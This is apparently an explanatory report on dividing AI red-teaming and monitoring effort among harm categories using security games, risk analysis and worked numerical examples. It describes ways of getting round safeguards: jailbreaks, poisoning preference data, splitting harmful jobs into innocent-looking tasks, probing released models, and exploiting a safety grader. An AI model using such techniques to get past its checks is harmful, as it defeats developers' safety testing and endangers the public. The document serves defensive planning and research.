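Suppose a developer divides one unit of coverage between biology and fraud. An unprotected attack does 100 units of harm in biology and 1 in fraud. A blocked attack does no harm and gains the attacker nothing. If the developer assumes a zero-sum game, it gives biology 99% of the coverage and loses at most 0.99, whoever attacks.

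Now suppose the attacker is a scammer, who values a successful fraud at 1 and a successful biological attack at only 0.1. The best plan then gives fraud 91% of the coverage and biology 9%. The scammer still chooses fraud, and the expected loss falls to 0.09. But if the attacker is a terrorist, the expected loss under this plan is 91. The plan beats the zero-sum plan only if the chance of facing a terrorist is below about 1%. The developer therefore risks far more by underestimating the attacker's hostility than by overestimating it.

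### Scoring 28 biological agents

The closest precedent for this kind of estimation is the Bioterrorism Risk Assessment that the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed in 2006. A presidential directive had called for regular assessments to guide spending on biodefence. DHS ranked 28 biological agents by the risk that terrorists would use them and the damage that would follow.

*Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008) describes how DHS assessed the risk of bioterrorism. DHS used an event tree, a branching diagram of what could happen, with a probability on each branch. Dozens of experts estimated how likely terrorists were to choose a particular target, choose a particular biological agent, acquire it and so on. Computer models estimated the casualties. This method is called probabilistic risk assessment, and engineers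 developed it for accidents such as reactor failures.

DHS asked the US National Research Council to review the work. The Council's 2008 report, *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment*, advised against using the assessment for decisions until DHS had corrected it. Its main objection was that terrorists observe defences and adjust, so the probability that they choose a course of action should be "an output of analysis, not an input". A terrorist may well switch to a second agent after the government stockpiles a vaccine against the first, whereas reinforcing one reactor valve doesn't make a different valve more likely to fail.

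Parnell and colleagues, who all sat on the Council's committee, add that multiplying many small probabilities can hide a serious threat. If experts had given each of five choices behind the attacks of 11 September 2001 a one-in-ten chance, the whole sequence would have had a probability of 1 in 100,000, and an attack that kills 3,000 people would have counted as 0.03 expected deaths. This argument is weaker than the first, because an event tree contains many sequences, and their small probabilities can add up to a large risk. The more serious problem is that the probabilities stay the same when the defences change, unless experts revise them.

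DHS also reported each agent's risk only relative to the total. The Council objected that this hid the size of the risks, while DHS said its customers in the White House wanted relative figures. Relative figures are enough to divide a fixed number of testing hours, but a developer can't use them to tell whether the budget is too small.

### Making attack probabilities an output

The Council proposed three alternatives:

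- A decision tree in which the terrorist's choices are decisions, made to achieve the terrorist's aims, and only matters outside the terrorist's control, such as whether an attempt to acquire an agent succeeds, are random.
- A three-level model in which the government makes visible investments, the terrorist responds, and the government then limits the damage with whatever it has already bought.
- A game whose payoffs vary at random, to reflect uncertainty about the consequences of each attack.

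The three-level model is a Stackelberg game with an extra move at the end. In the AI case, the developer would first test and fix the model, the misuser would then choose what to do, and the developer would respond with bans and monitoring.

In response to a draft of the Council's report, DHS (2008) said that intelligence analysts had already considered terrorists' aims and decisions when they estimated the probabilities. It also said that the Council had gone too far in rejecting the whole assessment, because risk experts disagreed about whether probabilistic risk assessment suited terrorism. A simpler scoring method, which DHS had run in parallel, had confirmed 75% to 80% of the priorities. That agreement suggests the ranking didn't depend much on the method, but it doesn't show that either method was right.

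DHS's best argument was that two of the alternatives assume terrorists know which choices will do the most damage, which even the US government can't always predict after years of modelling. A realistic model would need data on how much damage terrorists expect to do, and nobody has those data. *Probabilistic risk analysis and bioterrorism risk* (Ezell and von Winterfeldt, 2009) also defended the older approach, citing more than 30 years of use in fields such as industrial safety and medicine.

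Even a careful analyst's estimate of the probability of an attack can go out of date when defences change. But a game with invented payoffs isn't based on better information than the analyst's estimate.

*An Adversarial-Risk-Analysis Approach to Counterterrorist Online Surveillance* describes adversarial risk analysis as a hybrid of game theory and risk analysis that doesn't assume common knowledge. Common knowledge would mean that each side knows the other's payoffs, knows that the other knows its own, and so on. In adversarial risk analysis, the defender models the attacker's decision but treats the attacker's payoffs as uncertain.

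For example, suppose a criminal could turn to either fraud or hacking. The developer thinks that fraud is worth between 2 and 6 to this person and hacking between 1 and 4, with every value in each range equally likely. Hacking is then the better choice in 17% of cases. If stronger fraud safeguards halve the value of fraud, to between 1 and 3, the figure rises to 67%. The developer gets a probability of hacking that changes with the safeguards and never has to estimate it directly. However, someone still has to supply the two ranges.

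### Threat × vulnerability × consequence

Many security agencies have used a simpler formula:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that it succeeds, and consequence is the damage if it does. Cox argued in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* (2008) that methods that calculate risk by multiplying these three can fail to direct resources to where they would reduce risk most.

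One reason is that the three factors may be correlated. Suppose a jailbreak for one category works in half of all months, a misuser attacks in half of all months, and a successful attack causes a harm of 100. The formula gives a risk of 0.5 × 0.5 × 100 = 25 a month. But if the misuser attacks only in the months when the jailbreak works, the true risk is 50. A second category with the same harm, a threat and vulnerability of 0.6 each, and no correlation has a risk of 36. The formula ranks the second category higher, although the first is more dangerous.

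*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) uses an invented example with two types of attack and two groups of attackers to show that even accurate records of past attacks can mislead. Brown had also served on the Council's committee.

| Attackers | Attack A succeeds | Attack B succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
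| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

For each group, B is about twice as likely to succeed as A. A looks four times as likely to succeed in the bottom row only because the elite attackers mostly chose it. A defender who sees only that row would strengthen the defences against A. If that pushed attackers from A to B, each group would succeed about twice as often. An AI developer's logs could mislead it in the same way if skilled groups mostly try hacking and amateurs mostly try fraud. A high success rate in hacking might then reflect the attackers' skill more than the weakness of the safeguards.

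Risk estimates can also become wrong because an attacker reads them. Brown and Cox imagine an attacker who reads the defender's ranking of five possible attacks. The attacker avoids the top two because the defender may be ready for them, and the bottom two because they may be too unlikely to succeed. The attacker always chooses the third, so the attacks the defender ranked as most likely never happen. Another attacker might choose whichever attack the defender ranks as most likely to succeed, and then any ranking would prove correct.

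According to SecurityInfoWatch's *Study findings provide new insights into terrorism*, Cox preferred two-level models, which have the same structure as security games. The three factors of threat, vulnerability and consequence are still useful as a checklist. A later committee concluded in the National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) that treating risk as some function of them was a suitable framework. This is compatible with much of Cox's criticism, because a function of three factors need not be their product.

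### What evidence exists for AI misuse?

*The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) describes a way to judge how likely people are to use an AI system for a particular harmful purpose. The name stands for the framework's three stages, which are plausibility, performance and observed use. Each stage could supply a different input to an allocation of red-teaming effort.

| Stage | Question | Typical evidence | What it could help estimate |
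|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | Can the system do this at all? | Red teaming | Which harm categories to include |
| Performance | How well does it do it? | Benchmarks, experiments, cost models | Uplift, and the attacker's gain and cost |
| Observed use | Do people use it this way? | Monitoring, investigations, incident databases | Number of attempts, and who makes them |

Before the first stage, someone has to think of the harmful uses to test. Goldstein and Sastry suggest asking experts and studying how earlier systems were misused, but analysts may still imagine the wrong threat. In the 1980s, US officials worried that public encryption code would help the Soviet Union break into American networks, but the threat that emerged was criminals using encryption to hide. Analysts can make such mistakes by assuming that adversaries will act as the analysts would.

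A failed test at the plausibility stage doesn't prove that a model lacks an ability, because a better prompt or an extra tool might bring it out. Goldstein and Sastry therefore suggest a safety margin. If a model comes close to completing a dangerous task, and further training or tools could plausibly let it succeed, the developer should treat the task as possible.

Developers measure uplift at the performance stage, and their choice of comparison matters a great deal. In a 2023 exercise, students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology got chatbots to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens and explain how to make them. The exercise attracted policymakers' attention but didn't test whether the chatbots were more useful than a search engine. Goldstein and Sastry say that follow-up studies with such a comparison gave more mixed results. For cyberattacks, they suggest comparing the model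 with specialised software, with one person using that software, or with a large team.

Some harms allow more realistic experiments. To learn whether someone could fake public opinion with AI-written letters, Kreps and Kriner sent letters written by people and by a language model to 7,132 US state legislators. Legislators replied to the AI-written letters only a few per cent less often. Musser modelled the cost of running a propaganda campaign with a language model and found that the savings depended on how much of the model's output was usable and how likely the campaign was to be discovered. A developer could use a similar calculation to estimate how much a scammer gains from using the developer's model.

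Nobody can ethically run the equivalent experiment for a biological attack, so researchers use harmless stand-ins and expert ratings. The results are hard to turn into payoffs. On the scale Anthropic's biologists used, for instance, a rating of 2 doesn't mean twice as much added harm as a rating of 1.

An allocation would need something closer to

extra harm = H × (N₁p₁ − N₀p₀)

where *H* is the harm from one success, *N* is the number of attempts a year and *p* is the chance that an attempt succeeds. The subscript 1 means with the model and 0 means without it. Suppose five groups a year attempt a biological attack that would do 1,000 units of harm, and the model raises their chance of success from 1% to 1.5%. The extra harm is 25 units a year. If the model also encourages three more groups to try, the extra harm is 70. An uplift trial can provide evidence about the change in *p*, but not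 about how many more people would try.

Evidence about attempts comes from the third stage. Goldstein and Sastry recommend recording the exact use, the kind of actor and the frequency. They acknowledge that secrecy skews what investigators see, a problem that also affects companies' threat reports. Their framework sorts the evidence well but has no rule for turning it into a probability.

### Ranges and regret

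A developer that can't justify a single number may still be able to justify a range. Brown and Cox recommend robust optimisation, in which the defender lists the attack probabilities consistent with what it knows, then chooses the plan whose worst expected loss across them is smallest.

Their example has two possible attacks. Attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded against an undefended target. The defender can concentrate on one attack, cutting deaths from it to 100,000, or defend lightly against both, cutting deaths from either to 200,000. The attacker chooses whichever attack seems more likely to succeed.

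An attacker who can't investigate further will choose B, so the defender should concentrate on B. But if the attacker can find out in advance whether B would work, and switches to A if it wouldn't, concentrating on B saves 540,000 lives on average, while defending lightly against both saves 576,000. The table extends the example to an attacker who can investigate both attacks and chooses A if both would work.

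| Expected deaths (thousands) | No investigation | Can investigate B | Can investigate both | Largest loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrate on A | 600 | 612 | 450 | 612 | 540 |
| Concentrate on B | 60 | 180 | 342 | 342 | 198 |
| Defend lightly against both | 120 | 144 | 144 | 144 | 60 |

A plan's regret in a given situation is its loss minus the loss of the best plan for that situation. For instance, concentrating on B loses 342 in the third column, where the best plan loses 144, so its regret is 198. A minimax-regret plan is the one whose largest regret is smallest. Here, the same plan also minimises the largest loss.

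The two methods can disagree when some losses are almost unavoidable. Suppose a developer loses 990 with a biology-heavy plan and 1,000 with a fraud-heavy plan if a capable terrorist appears. If only scammers appear, it loses 60 with the biology-heavy plan and 10 with the fraud-heavy plan. The biology-heavy plan has the smaller maximum loss, but its largest regret is 50, compared with 10 for the fraud-heavy plan. Minimising regret puts effort where it makes the most difference, which suits a developer whose biology testing can achieve little more. It would be a poor guide for a developer that had underestimated what that testing could achieve.

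Both methods still require judgement, because the answer depends on which situations the developer includes. If the range of situations is so wide that any attacker might do anything, robust optimisation gives the maximin plan again.

Ranges can also show which estimates are worth improving. Suppose Brown and Cox's attacker could research the chances of success, and the only possible findings were 40% or 80% for B and 25% or 35% for A. B would be the better choice in every case, so the research would change nothing for the attacker or the defender. A developer can skip an expensive study if no plausible result would change how it divides its testing hours.

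### Learning from repeated attacks

A defender can also learn an attacker's payoffs by changing its defences and watching which target the attacker chooses. In the guard-and-thief example, suppose the guard's employer knows that the side room is worth 1 to the thief but not what the front room is worth. If the guard watches the front half the time and the thief still goes there, the front room must be worth at least 1. The employer can then have the guard watch the front three-quarters of the time and see where the thief goes. The thief switches rooms at some share of guard time, and each attack halves the range in which that share could lie, so ten attacks locate it to within 0.1 percentage points.

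Sinha and colleagues describe a general method of this kind for attackers who always choose their best target. The number of plans the defender has to try grows only moderately with the size of the game. Real attackers make mistakes, so a defender facing them would need more observations. Some attackers may also deliberately mislead the defender.

Fraud suits this approach because attempts are frequent. A developer with records of 10,000 independent attempts could estimate, to within about one percentage point, the share that used a particular method. If losses rose after the developer changed a safeguard, it could reverse the change within weeks. It would have to redo its estimates as models and scams changed, but new data would keep arriving.

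It would be too dangerous for a developer to learn about biological weapons by waiting for successful attacks, and the absence of attacks provides little information. If attacks occurred at random at an average rate of one every 3.3 years, there would be a 5% chance of seeing none in a decade. To rule out a rate of one per century with 95% confidence, a developer would need about 300 years without an attack, during which neither the attackers nor the technology changed.

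Blocked requests are more common than attacks, and a developer can use them to learn who is interested in biological weapons and what those people ask for. But most people who ask a dangerous question never build anything, so the number of blocked requests is a poor measure of how many attacks would follow if the safeguards failed.

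## How do the allocation rules compare on one worked example?

Suppose a developer has 400 hours of red teaming to divide among three harm categories. Each category has one serious weakness, and the chance that the weakness survives *h* hours of testing is exp(−*kh*), as in the model of search and repair described earlier. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Category | Harm from an attack if the weakness remains, *v* | Discovery rate per hour, *k* | Share of attacks, *p* |
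|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 100 | 0.01 | 1% |
| Cyber | 40 | 0.02 | 19% |
| Fraud | 10 | 0.04 | 80% |

A category's residual harm, the average harm an attack there can still do after testing, is *v* · exp(−*kh*). Biology's weakness is the most harmful and takes the longest to find, while most attacks are in the fraud category.

### The worst-case rule

A worst-case allocation makes the highest residual harm as low as possible. If biology stood at 10 and fraud at 5, the developer could lower the maximum by moving an hour from fraud to biology, and could go on doing so until the two were equal. Every category that gets any hours therefore ends up at the same residual harm, *V*. Setting *v* · exp(−*kh*) equal to *V* gives

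*h* = (1/*k*) · ln(*v*/*V*)

A category gets no hours if its *v* is already below *V*. The hours must add up to 400, which determines *V*:

100 · ln(100/*V*) + 50 · ln(40/*V*) + 25 · ln(10/*V*) = 400

This simplifies to 702.5 − 175 · ln *V* = 400, so ln *V* is 1.729 and *V* is about 5.6. Biology gets 288 hours, cyber 98 and fraud 14.

*A Quantal Response Analysis of Defender-Attacker Sequential Security Games* (2024) reaches the same rule for two sites, provided equal losses are feasible. This developer would need 92 hours to bring biology down to cyber's starting level of 40, so with fewer it would use them all on biology. It would divide any further hours between biology and cyber, and fraud would get its first hour only once the other two had used 300. ORIGAMI, which Kiekintveld and colleagues devised for patrols, adds targets one by one in the same way.

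### The frequency-based rule

A frequency-based allocation minimises the average harm per attack, Σ *p* · *v* · exp(−*kh*), with the shares *p* held fixed. One more hour in a category lowers this average by about *p* · *v* · *k* · exp(−*kh*). If an hour achieves more in cyber than in fraud, the developer should move hours to cyber until the two returns are equal. Calling the common return μ (mu) gives

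*h* = (1/*k*) · ln(*pvk*/μ)

A category gets no hours if even its first hour would achieve less than μ. With 400 hours in total, μ is about 0.0036, and biology gets 101 hours, cyber 187 and fraud 112.

This is also the standard rule for finding a lost ship. Searchers put their effort wherever the rate of return is currently highest until the effort runs out, as *On the true detection probability of the uniformly optimal search plan* (2023) explains. The chance that the ship is in a given area corresponds to *p* · *v* here. *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability* (Hong, 2026) traces the theory to the US Navy's hunt for submarines in the Second World War and notes that the US Coast Guard's search-and-rescue software relies on it.

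The first hour spent on fraud lowers average harm by 0.32, compared with 0.152 for cyber and 0.01 for biology. The developer therefore starts with fraud, then adds cyber after 19 hours and biology after 223, which is the reverse of the worst-case order.

Once all three categories have some hours, though, the two rules divide any further hours identically, with 57% going to biology, 29% to cyber and 14% to fraud. These proportions depend only on 1/*k*, the average time it takes to find each weakness. The rules therefore differ only in how they divide the earlier hours, and a developer with a budget well above 300 hours can allocate an extra 100 without deciding which rule is right.

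### Which plan does better?

The table compares the two plans with an equal split and a mixed plan derived below. Attackers who "switch" choose whichever category has the highest residual harm. Hours are rounded, so they may not add up to exactly 400.

| Plan | Hours (biology / cyber / fraud) | Harm if nobody switches | If 14% switch | If everyone switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case | 288 / 98 / 14 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
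| Frequency-based | 101 / 187 / 112 | 0.64 | 5.6 | 36.3 |
| Equal split | 133 / 133 / 133 | 0.83 | 4.4 | 26.4 |
| Mixed | 223 / 105 / 71 | 1.5 | 2.8 | 10.7 |

The worst-case plan leaves residual harm of 5.6 in all three categories, so the loss is the same whichever one attackers choose. The frequency-based plan leaves residual harm of 36.3 in biology, 0.96 in cyber and 0.11 in fraud. If attackers' shares stay fixed, only one attack in 100 targets biology, and the average loss is 0.64.

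If a share *s* of attackers switches, the frequency-based plan loses 0.64 · (1 − *s*) + 36.3 · *s*. This equals the worst-case plan's loss of 5.6 when *s* is about 14%, and the worst-case plan is better only above that share. The threshold stays at 14% for any budget above 300 hours, because further hours shrink every loss by the same proportion.

Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *Nature plays with dice*, found that defenders should concentrate on a few priority sites against chance events and spread their resources against an adversary. In this example, the worst-case plan instead concentrates the hours, putting 72% of them in biology. The results differ because returns to protection are constant in their model but decline in red teaming. When each unit of resource removes a fixed amount of damage, the best site for the first unit is still the best for the next. Declining returns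 spread the hours across categories even when attack shares are fixed.

Neither solution matches the common practice of allocating hours in proportion to risk. Dividing the 400 hours in proportion to *p* · *v* would give biology 24 hours, cyber 183 and fraud 193. With fixed shares, this division loses 0.98, which is worse than splitting the hours equally. Proportional allocation gives fraud far more hours than are needed to find an easy weakness.

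Shan and Zhuang (2013), in *Hybrid defensive resource allocations in the face of partially strategic attackers*, studied the same kind of mixture using 47 American urban areas and a $675 million budget. They proved that a break-even share of non-strategic attackers exists. In their main cases, planning for a strategic attacker was better below that share, which ranged from 73% to 100%. The equivalent share in this example is 86%.

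Their lowest figure comes from a case in which non-strategic attackers hit only New York or Chicago. A government that plans only for these attackers spends about $400 million on New York and $273 million on Chicago. It loses $7.5 million on average if the attacker is non-strategic, but $57 million if a strategic attacker hits undefended San Francisco. The worst-case plan loses about $21 million either way. Shan and Zhuang conclude that game-theoretic plans are robust, though they acknowledge that the threshold can fall below 50% in extreme cases. Their result also depends partly on non-strategic attackers never attacking most cities, because a plan built for such attackers leaves those cities undefended.

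The 14% refers only to people who would turn to biological weapons if those offered the most harm. A criminal who moves freely between fraud and hacking but would not use a pathogen can cause harm of at most 0.96 under the frequency-based plan, compared with 5.6 under the worst-case plan. Such people strengthen the case for the frequency-based plan, however many of them there are. Published cases of misuse show people changing method or provider much more often than category, so 14% looks high for the share who would turn to biological weapons.

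### Planning for a mixture

The developer can combine the two rules. If 14% of attackers switch to the category with the highest residual harm, and that category is biology, then biology receives 14.9% of attacks (the 14% plus 1% of the other 86%). Cyber receives 16.3% and fraud 68.8%. With these shares, the frequency-based formula gives about 223 hours to biology, 105 to cyber and 71 to fraud.

The developer then has to check that biology is the switchers' best choice under this plan. It is, because residual harm is 10.7 in biology, 4.9 in cyber and 0.6 in fraud. If another category had higher residual harm than biology, the switchers would move, and the developer would have to recalculate with the switchers split among the tied categories. *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources* (Powell, 2007) analyses threats that mix strategic and non-strategic parts in this way,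 such as diseases that can come from terrorists or from nature.

At the break-even share, the mixed plan loses 2.8, half as much as either pure plan. It also doesn't require an accurate estimate of the share, since the plan built for 14% does better than both pure plans whenever the true share is between about 3% and 45%. The worst-case plan is the best possible one only when at least 82% of attackers switch. Below that, enough people commit fraud regardless of the plan to justify spending more than 14 hours on fraud.

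Poker programs show the same pattern. In *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007) built programs to exploit particular opponents. One won 137 thousandths of a small bet per hand against its intended opponent but lost to all six others. A program that played close to equilibrium won 36 thousandths against that opponent but lost to none of the seven. The researchers then designed programs for an opponent who follows the expected pattern with some fixed probability and otherwise plays freely. These programs won slightly less against the expected opponent, but an unexpected one could win much less from them. Similarly, the mixed plan does 0.86 worse than the frequency-based plan if nobody switches and 25.6 better if everyone does.

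### Changing the inputs

The table shows how the hours change when one input changes.

| Change | Worst-case hours (biology / cyber / fraud) | Frequency-based hours (biology / cyber / fraud) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 288 / 98 / 14 | 101 / 187 / 112 |
| *k* for biology halves | 357 / 43 / 0 | 91 / 194 / 115 |
| *k* for cyber halves | 244 / 152 / 3 | 49 / 252 / 99 |
| *v* for biology rises tenfold | 374 / 26 / 0 | 200 / 121 / 79 |
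| *p* for biology falls to 0.1%, and fraud's rises to match | 288 / 98 / 14 | 2 / 252 / 145 |

When the biology weakness becomes harder to find, the worst-case rule gives biology more hours. Attackers who can switch categories would otherwise move to biology, so the developer has to keep its residual harm equal to cyber's, and each reduction now takes twice as long. *Games and Terrorism* (Sandler and Siqueira, 2008) reports the same result from Powell's model, where a defender has to strengthen a site that has become harder to defend. The residual harm common to biology and cyber, *V*, rises from 5.6 to 16.8. Fraud gets no hours because its harm is only 10 even without testing, which is below *V*.

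The frequency-based rule now gives biology 91 hours instead of 101, because each early hour there achieves half as much as before. At the old value of μ, biology would get only 64 hours. The developer then redivides the 37 freed hours, and 27 of them go back to biology.

The frequency-based rule can also give a category more hours when it becomes more difficult. Halving *k* for cyber raises its hours from 187 to 252. At a given μ, a small fall in *k* raises a category's hours if it already gets more than its average search time, 1/*k*, and lowers them if it gets less. Cyber's 187 hours were well above its average search time of 50. Biology's 101 hours were almost equal to its average search time of 100, and halving *k* doubled that time to 200, which left biology's hours well below it.

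Making a biological attack ten times as harmful increases biology's hours under both rules. It also lowers the break-even share from 14% to about 9%, because a mistake about switching now does more harm. The worst-case plan looks odd in this case because it assigns no hours to fraud, the target of 80% of attacks.

The last row should worry a developer most. The frequency-based rule gives biology 101 hours if biological attacks make up 1% of the total but two hours if they make up 0.1%, and the true share is about the hardest thing to establish in the example. If the developer assumes 0.1% and the truth is 1%, the average loss is 1.05 instead of 0.64, even if no attackers switch categories. Residual harm in biology is then 98, so the loss would be far higher if a few attackers switched to it.

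Hong makes the general point that the best search plan under the searcher's own probabilities may not be the best under the true ones. Hong also proves that the chance of finding the target approaches certainty as the search goes on, whatever the initial probabilities. That result offers limited reassurance here. Above 300 hours, residual harm in biology falls with every extra hour under both plans, but it stays 6.4 times as high under the frequency-based plan as under the worst-case plan.

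### Attackers who probe, and hours that cannot move

The comparison so far assumes that switchers choose a category by its average residual harm, without knowing which weaknesses the testers missed. Switchers who can probe a released model may find out. Under the worst-case plan, the weakness survives with probability 5.6% in biology, 14% in cyber and 56% in fraud. If these outcomes are independent, an attacker who finds the remaining weaknesses and uses the most harmful one does 15.5 units of harm on average, not 5.6. Under the frequency-based plan, the same attacker does 37.0, barely more than without probing, because biology already accounted for nearly all of the danger. The break-even share rises to 19%. The worst-case plan still protects better against switchers, but its guarantee of 5.6 holds only if they choose without probing.

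The example also ignores weaknesses that several categories share, and it treats the 400 hours as interchangeable, although real testing hours are not. *Allocating multiple defensive resources in a zero-sum game setting* (Golany, Goldberg and Rothblum, 2012) proves that with a single kind of resource, a bigger budget never requires a defender to take protection away from a site, but with two kinds it can. In the paper's example, one unit of the first resource starts at the more valuable of two sites. When two units of a second resource arrive, the best plan sends both to that site and moves the first resource entirely to the other. A developer that gains a lot of computing power may similarly need to reassign its specialists, if automated testing can take over some of their work but not all.

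The developer in the example knows *k* before testing starts and never revises the plan. In practice it would have to estimate *k* from early attempts, for instance with the time-to-first-jailbreak method that Talokar and colleagues use. *CART* (2026) describes automated red teaming that starts without known failure rates, samples broadly, and then gives more of its remaining budget to the risk categories that produce failures. In this example, such a system would find its first failures mostly in fraud, where testers find the weakness four times as fast as in biology. A developer that followed the failures without weighing their severity would test biology too little under either rule.

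## What has been proposed or tried for AI systems?

Kim and three colleagues have proposed dividing evaluation effort much as in the worked example, with areas of use as the targets and reviewers as the guards. One of the colleagues is Tambe, whose group designed most of the patrol systems. They published the proposal in May 2026 in a conference track for early-stage ideas. It is a research agenda without an experiment or a solved game, and it ends with a call for "empirical testbeds".

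### Three uses for a security game

The proposal covers three stages in a model's life, starting with training. Developers train models partly on people's judgements of which of two answers is better, and a dishonest annotator can corrupt those judgements. Kim and colleagues cite research in which corrupting 1% to 5% of such data noticeably changed a model's answers. In their game, the attacker chooses which data to corrupt, and the defender commits in advance to a rule for rechecking data. Annotators would rarely know the whole rule, but they might learn whose work tends to be rechecked, so Kim and colleagues assume, as a precaution, that the attacker knows the rule.

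This use is the closest of the three to a patrol, because annotators submit their work before the auditor draws a sample and so can't know which judgements will be checked. If the auditor rechecks a random 10% of judgements and recognises every corrupted one in the sample, an annotator who corrupts 20 has an 88% chance of being caught.

The second stage is evaluation, which includes red teaming. The third is deployment, where a company with several models must decide which one handles each task. Here the targets are the tasks, the scarce resource is the models' capacity, and an "attack" can be a malicious prompt or an ordinary failure. Kim and colleagues warn that a company often doesn't know how each model's risks vary between tasks, so it would have to learn this while the models were in use.

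### Domains as targets, reviewers as guards

For evaluation, the targets are domains such as coding, medicine and law. The resources are reviewers, who may be human experts, weaker language models or teams of AI agents. A model may make more mistakes in coding than in medicine, but medical mistakes can do far more harm, so the domains have different payoffs. The game determines how much reviewing each domain gets. Reviewers then use red teaming and jailbreaking within their assigned domain. An organisation could repeat the calculation after release as part of continuous monitoring.

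In Kim and colleagues' proposal, the adversary can represent either an attacker who looks for lightly monitored areas or uncertainty about where failures will occur. The first calls for something like the worst-case rule and the second for the frequency-based rule, and these two rules gave biology very different hours in the worked example. An organisation would have to decide which kind of adversary it faces before it could learn anything useful from the game.

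In a February version, Kim and colleagues also promised "strategically randomized audit policies" for evaluation, but the published version leaves that passage out. Randomising suits monitoring after release better than testing before it, because misusers can probe the finished model.

Kim and colleagues list several obstacles to using the game for evaluation:

- setting payoffs and failure probabilities that reflect rare disasters as well as average errors;
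- keeping up as models and attackers change;
- representing human reviewers, weaker models and automated tests in one game, although each makes different mistakes;
- defining targets when a task combines several steps or tools;
- learning how attackers behave from limited data, such as jailbreak logs and red-team records.

Estimating the payoffs and probabilities looks like the most serious obstacle. The National Research Council objected mainly to the attack probabilities in the US bioterrorism assessment, and the frequency-based plan in the worked example was very sensitive to biology's share of attacks.

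Learning attackers' behaviour is almost as hard, because red-team records don't show which category a criminal would choose.

The standard security game, which Kim and colleagues adopt, treats each target separately. This is also a serious problem because misusers already split harmful jobs into innocent-looking tasks and combine the results.

The other two obstacles seem more manageable. A developer can recalculate its plan for each new model. Differences between reviewers complicate the mathematics, but they also leave the developer with fewer choices, because specialists can rarely move between domains. The main choices left are how to use computing power and engineers' time, and which specialists to hire.

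### Dividing money between testing and repair

*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) solves a game in which a defender divides an AI security budget among automated testing, human red teaming and incident response (repairing the system after an attacker has got in). The attacker sees this investment and decides how hard to search for a weakness.

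The two sides race to find it. If the attacker would find it at rate *a* and the defender at rate *m*, the attacker wins with probability *a*/(*a* + *m*). An attacker who wins can use the weakness until the defender repairs it, which takes 1/*μ* on average, where *μ* is the repair rate. Searching stops being worthwhile for the attacker when

*m* · *μ* ≥ *v* · *r*/*c*

where *v* is the value of the weakness per unit of time, *r* is how fast the attacker's search works per unit of effort, and *c* is the cost of a unit of effort.

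In Majumdar and Chavan's main numerical case, *m* and *μ* both start at 1 and the right-hand side is 4. The attacker then wins half the time. The defender could deter the attacker by doubling both rates or by quadrupling either one. But deterrence may cost more than it saves. At one set of prices, the defender's best plan is to raise discovery by 9% and repair speed by 63%. The attacker still wins a third of the time, but the average time the system is compromised, counting failed attacks as zero, falls from 0.5 to 0.2.

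Majumdar and Chavan chose these numbers as illustrations and did not calibrate them to real attacks. The game also has one weakness and one attacker, so it can't show how to divide testing between biology and fraud. It treats automated and human testing as substitutes, so a defender should buy whichever finds weaknesses more cheaply. That may be reasonable for software flaws, but not where only a specialist can tell whether an answer is dangerous. The value of fast repair also varies by category, since banning an account can cut short a scam, but a developer can't take back a working protocol for a pathogen.

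Another result in the same paper is more useful for dividing effort between categories. Suppose there are *N* possible attacks, each round of testing has at least a probability *ε* of finding any given attack that still works, and every fix lasts. The chance that any attack still works after *t* rounds is then at most *N*(1 − *ε*)ᵗ. With 1,000 attacks and *ε* = 1%, about 1,000 rounds are enough for 95% confidence that none still works.

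The guarantee no longer holds if testers never look at some of the attacks. This is a reason to give every category some testing, which the worst-case rule doesn't always do. If the list of possible attacks keeps growing, testers can eventually fix each one without ever having all of them fixed at once. *A Theoretical Game of Attacks via Compositional Skills* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) similarly finds that a defender with a fixed budget falls behind as the space of possible attacks grows.

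### Training a model against itself

Other researchers use game theory to train the model itself. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which one language model plays both attacker and defender. The model rewrites a starting prompt as the attacker, then answers the rewritten prompt as the defender, and a separate judge model scores the exchange. Some starting prompts are harmless, so the defender can't win by refusing everything. Training rewards both roles, and each adapts as the other improves.

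In the theoretical version, the judge gives each exchange a score between −1 and 1. The defender tries to raise the score and the attacker to lower it, so the game is zero-sum. Liu and colleagues prove that, in a Nash equilibrium, the defender's answer to every possible prompt scores at least 0, which they define as safe.

The proof assumes that a plain refusal scores 0. Because the defender can always refuse, its average score in equilibrium can't be negative. No single prompt can lead to a negative score either, because the attacker would then use that prompt every time and make the average negative. If the judge scored refusals at −0.2 instead, the same reasoning would guarantee only a score of at least −0.2 on each prompt.

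"Safe" here means that the judge rates the answer as safe, and testers in Anthropic's bug bounty succeeded mostly by exploiting the grader. *MAGIC* (2026), which presents a rival method, adds that the guarantee covers only the average answer to each prompt. A model whose answers to a prompt scored 0.2 nine times and −1 once would average 0.08 and meet the guarantee, even though one answer in ten was harmful.

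Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an exact equilibrium is hard to reach in practice. They also use some rewards that aren't zero-sum, such as one for the attacker when it preserves the intent of the starting prompt. The measured results are therefore better evidence than the theorem. They trained five small open-weight models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. The table shows the results for the largest, Qwen2.5-14B.

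| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Disguised harmful prompts that succeeded, first benchmark | 16.9% | 8.0% |
| Disguised harmful prompts that succeeded, second benchmark | 74.2% | 37.2% |
| Success rate of an automated attacker that plans over several turns | 76% | 66% |
| Harmless but suspicious-looking prompts answered | 99.2% | 96.9% |

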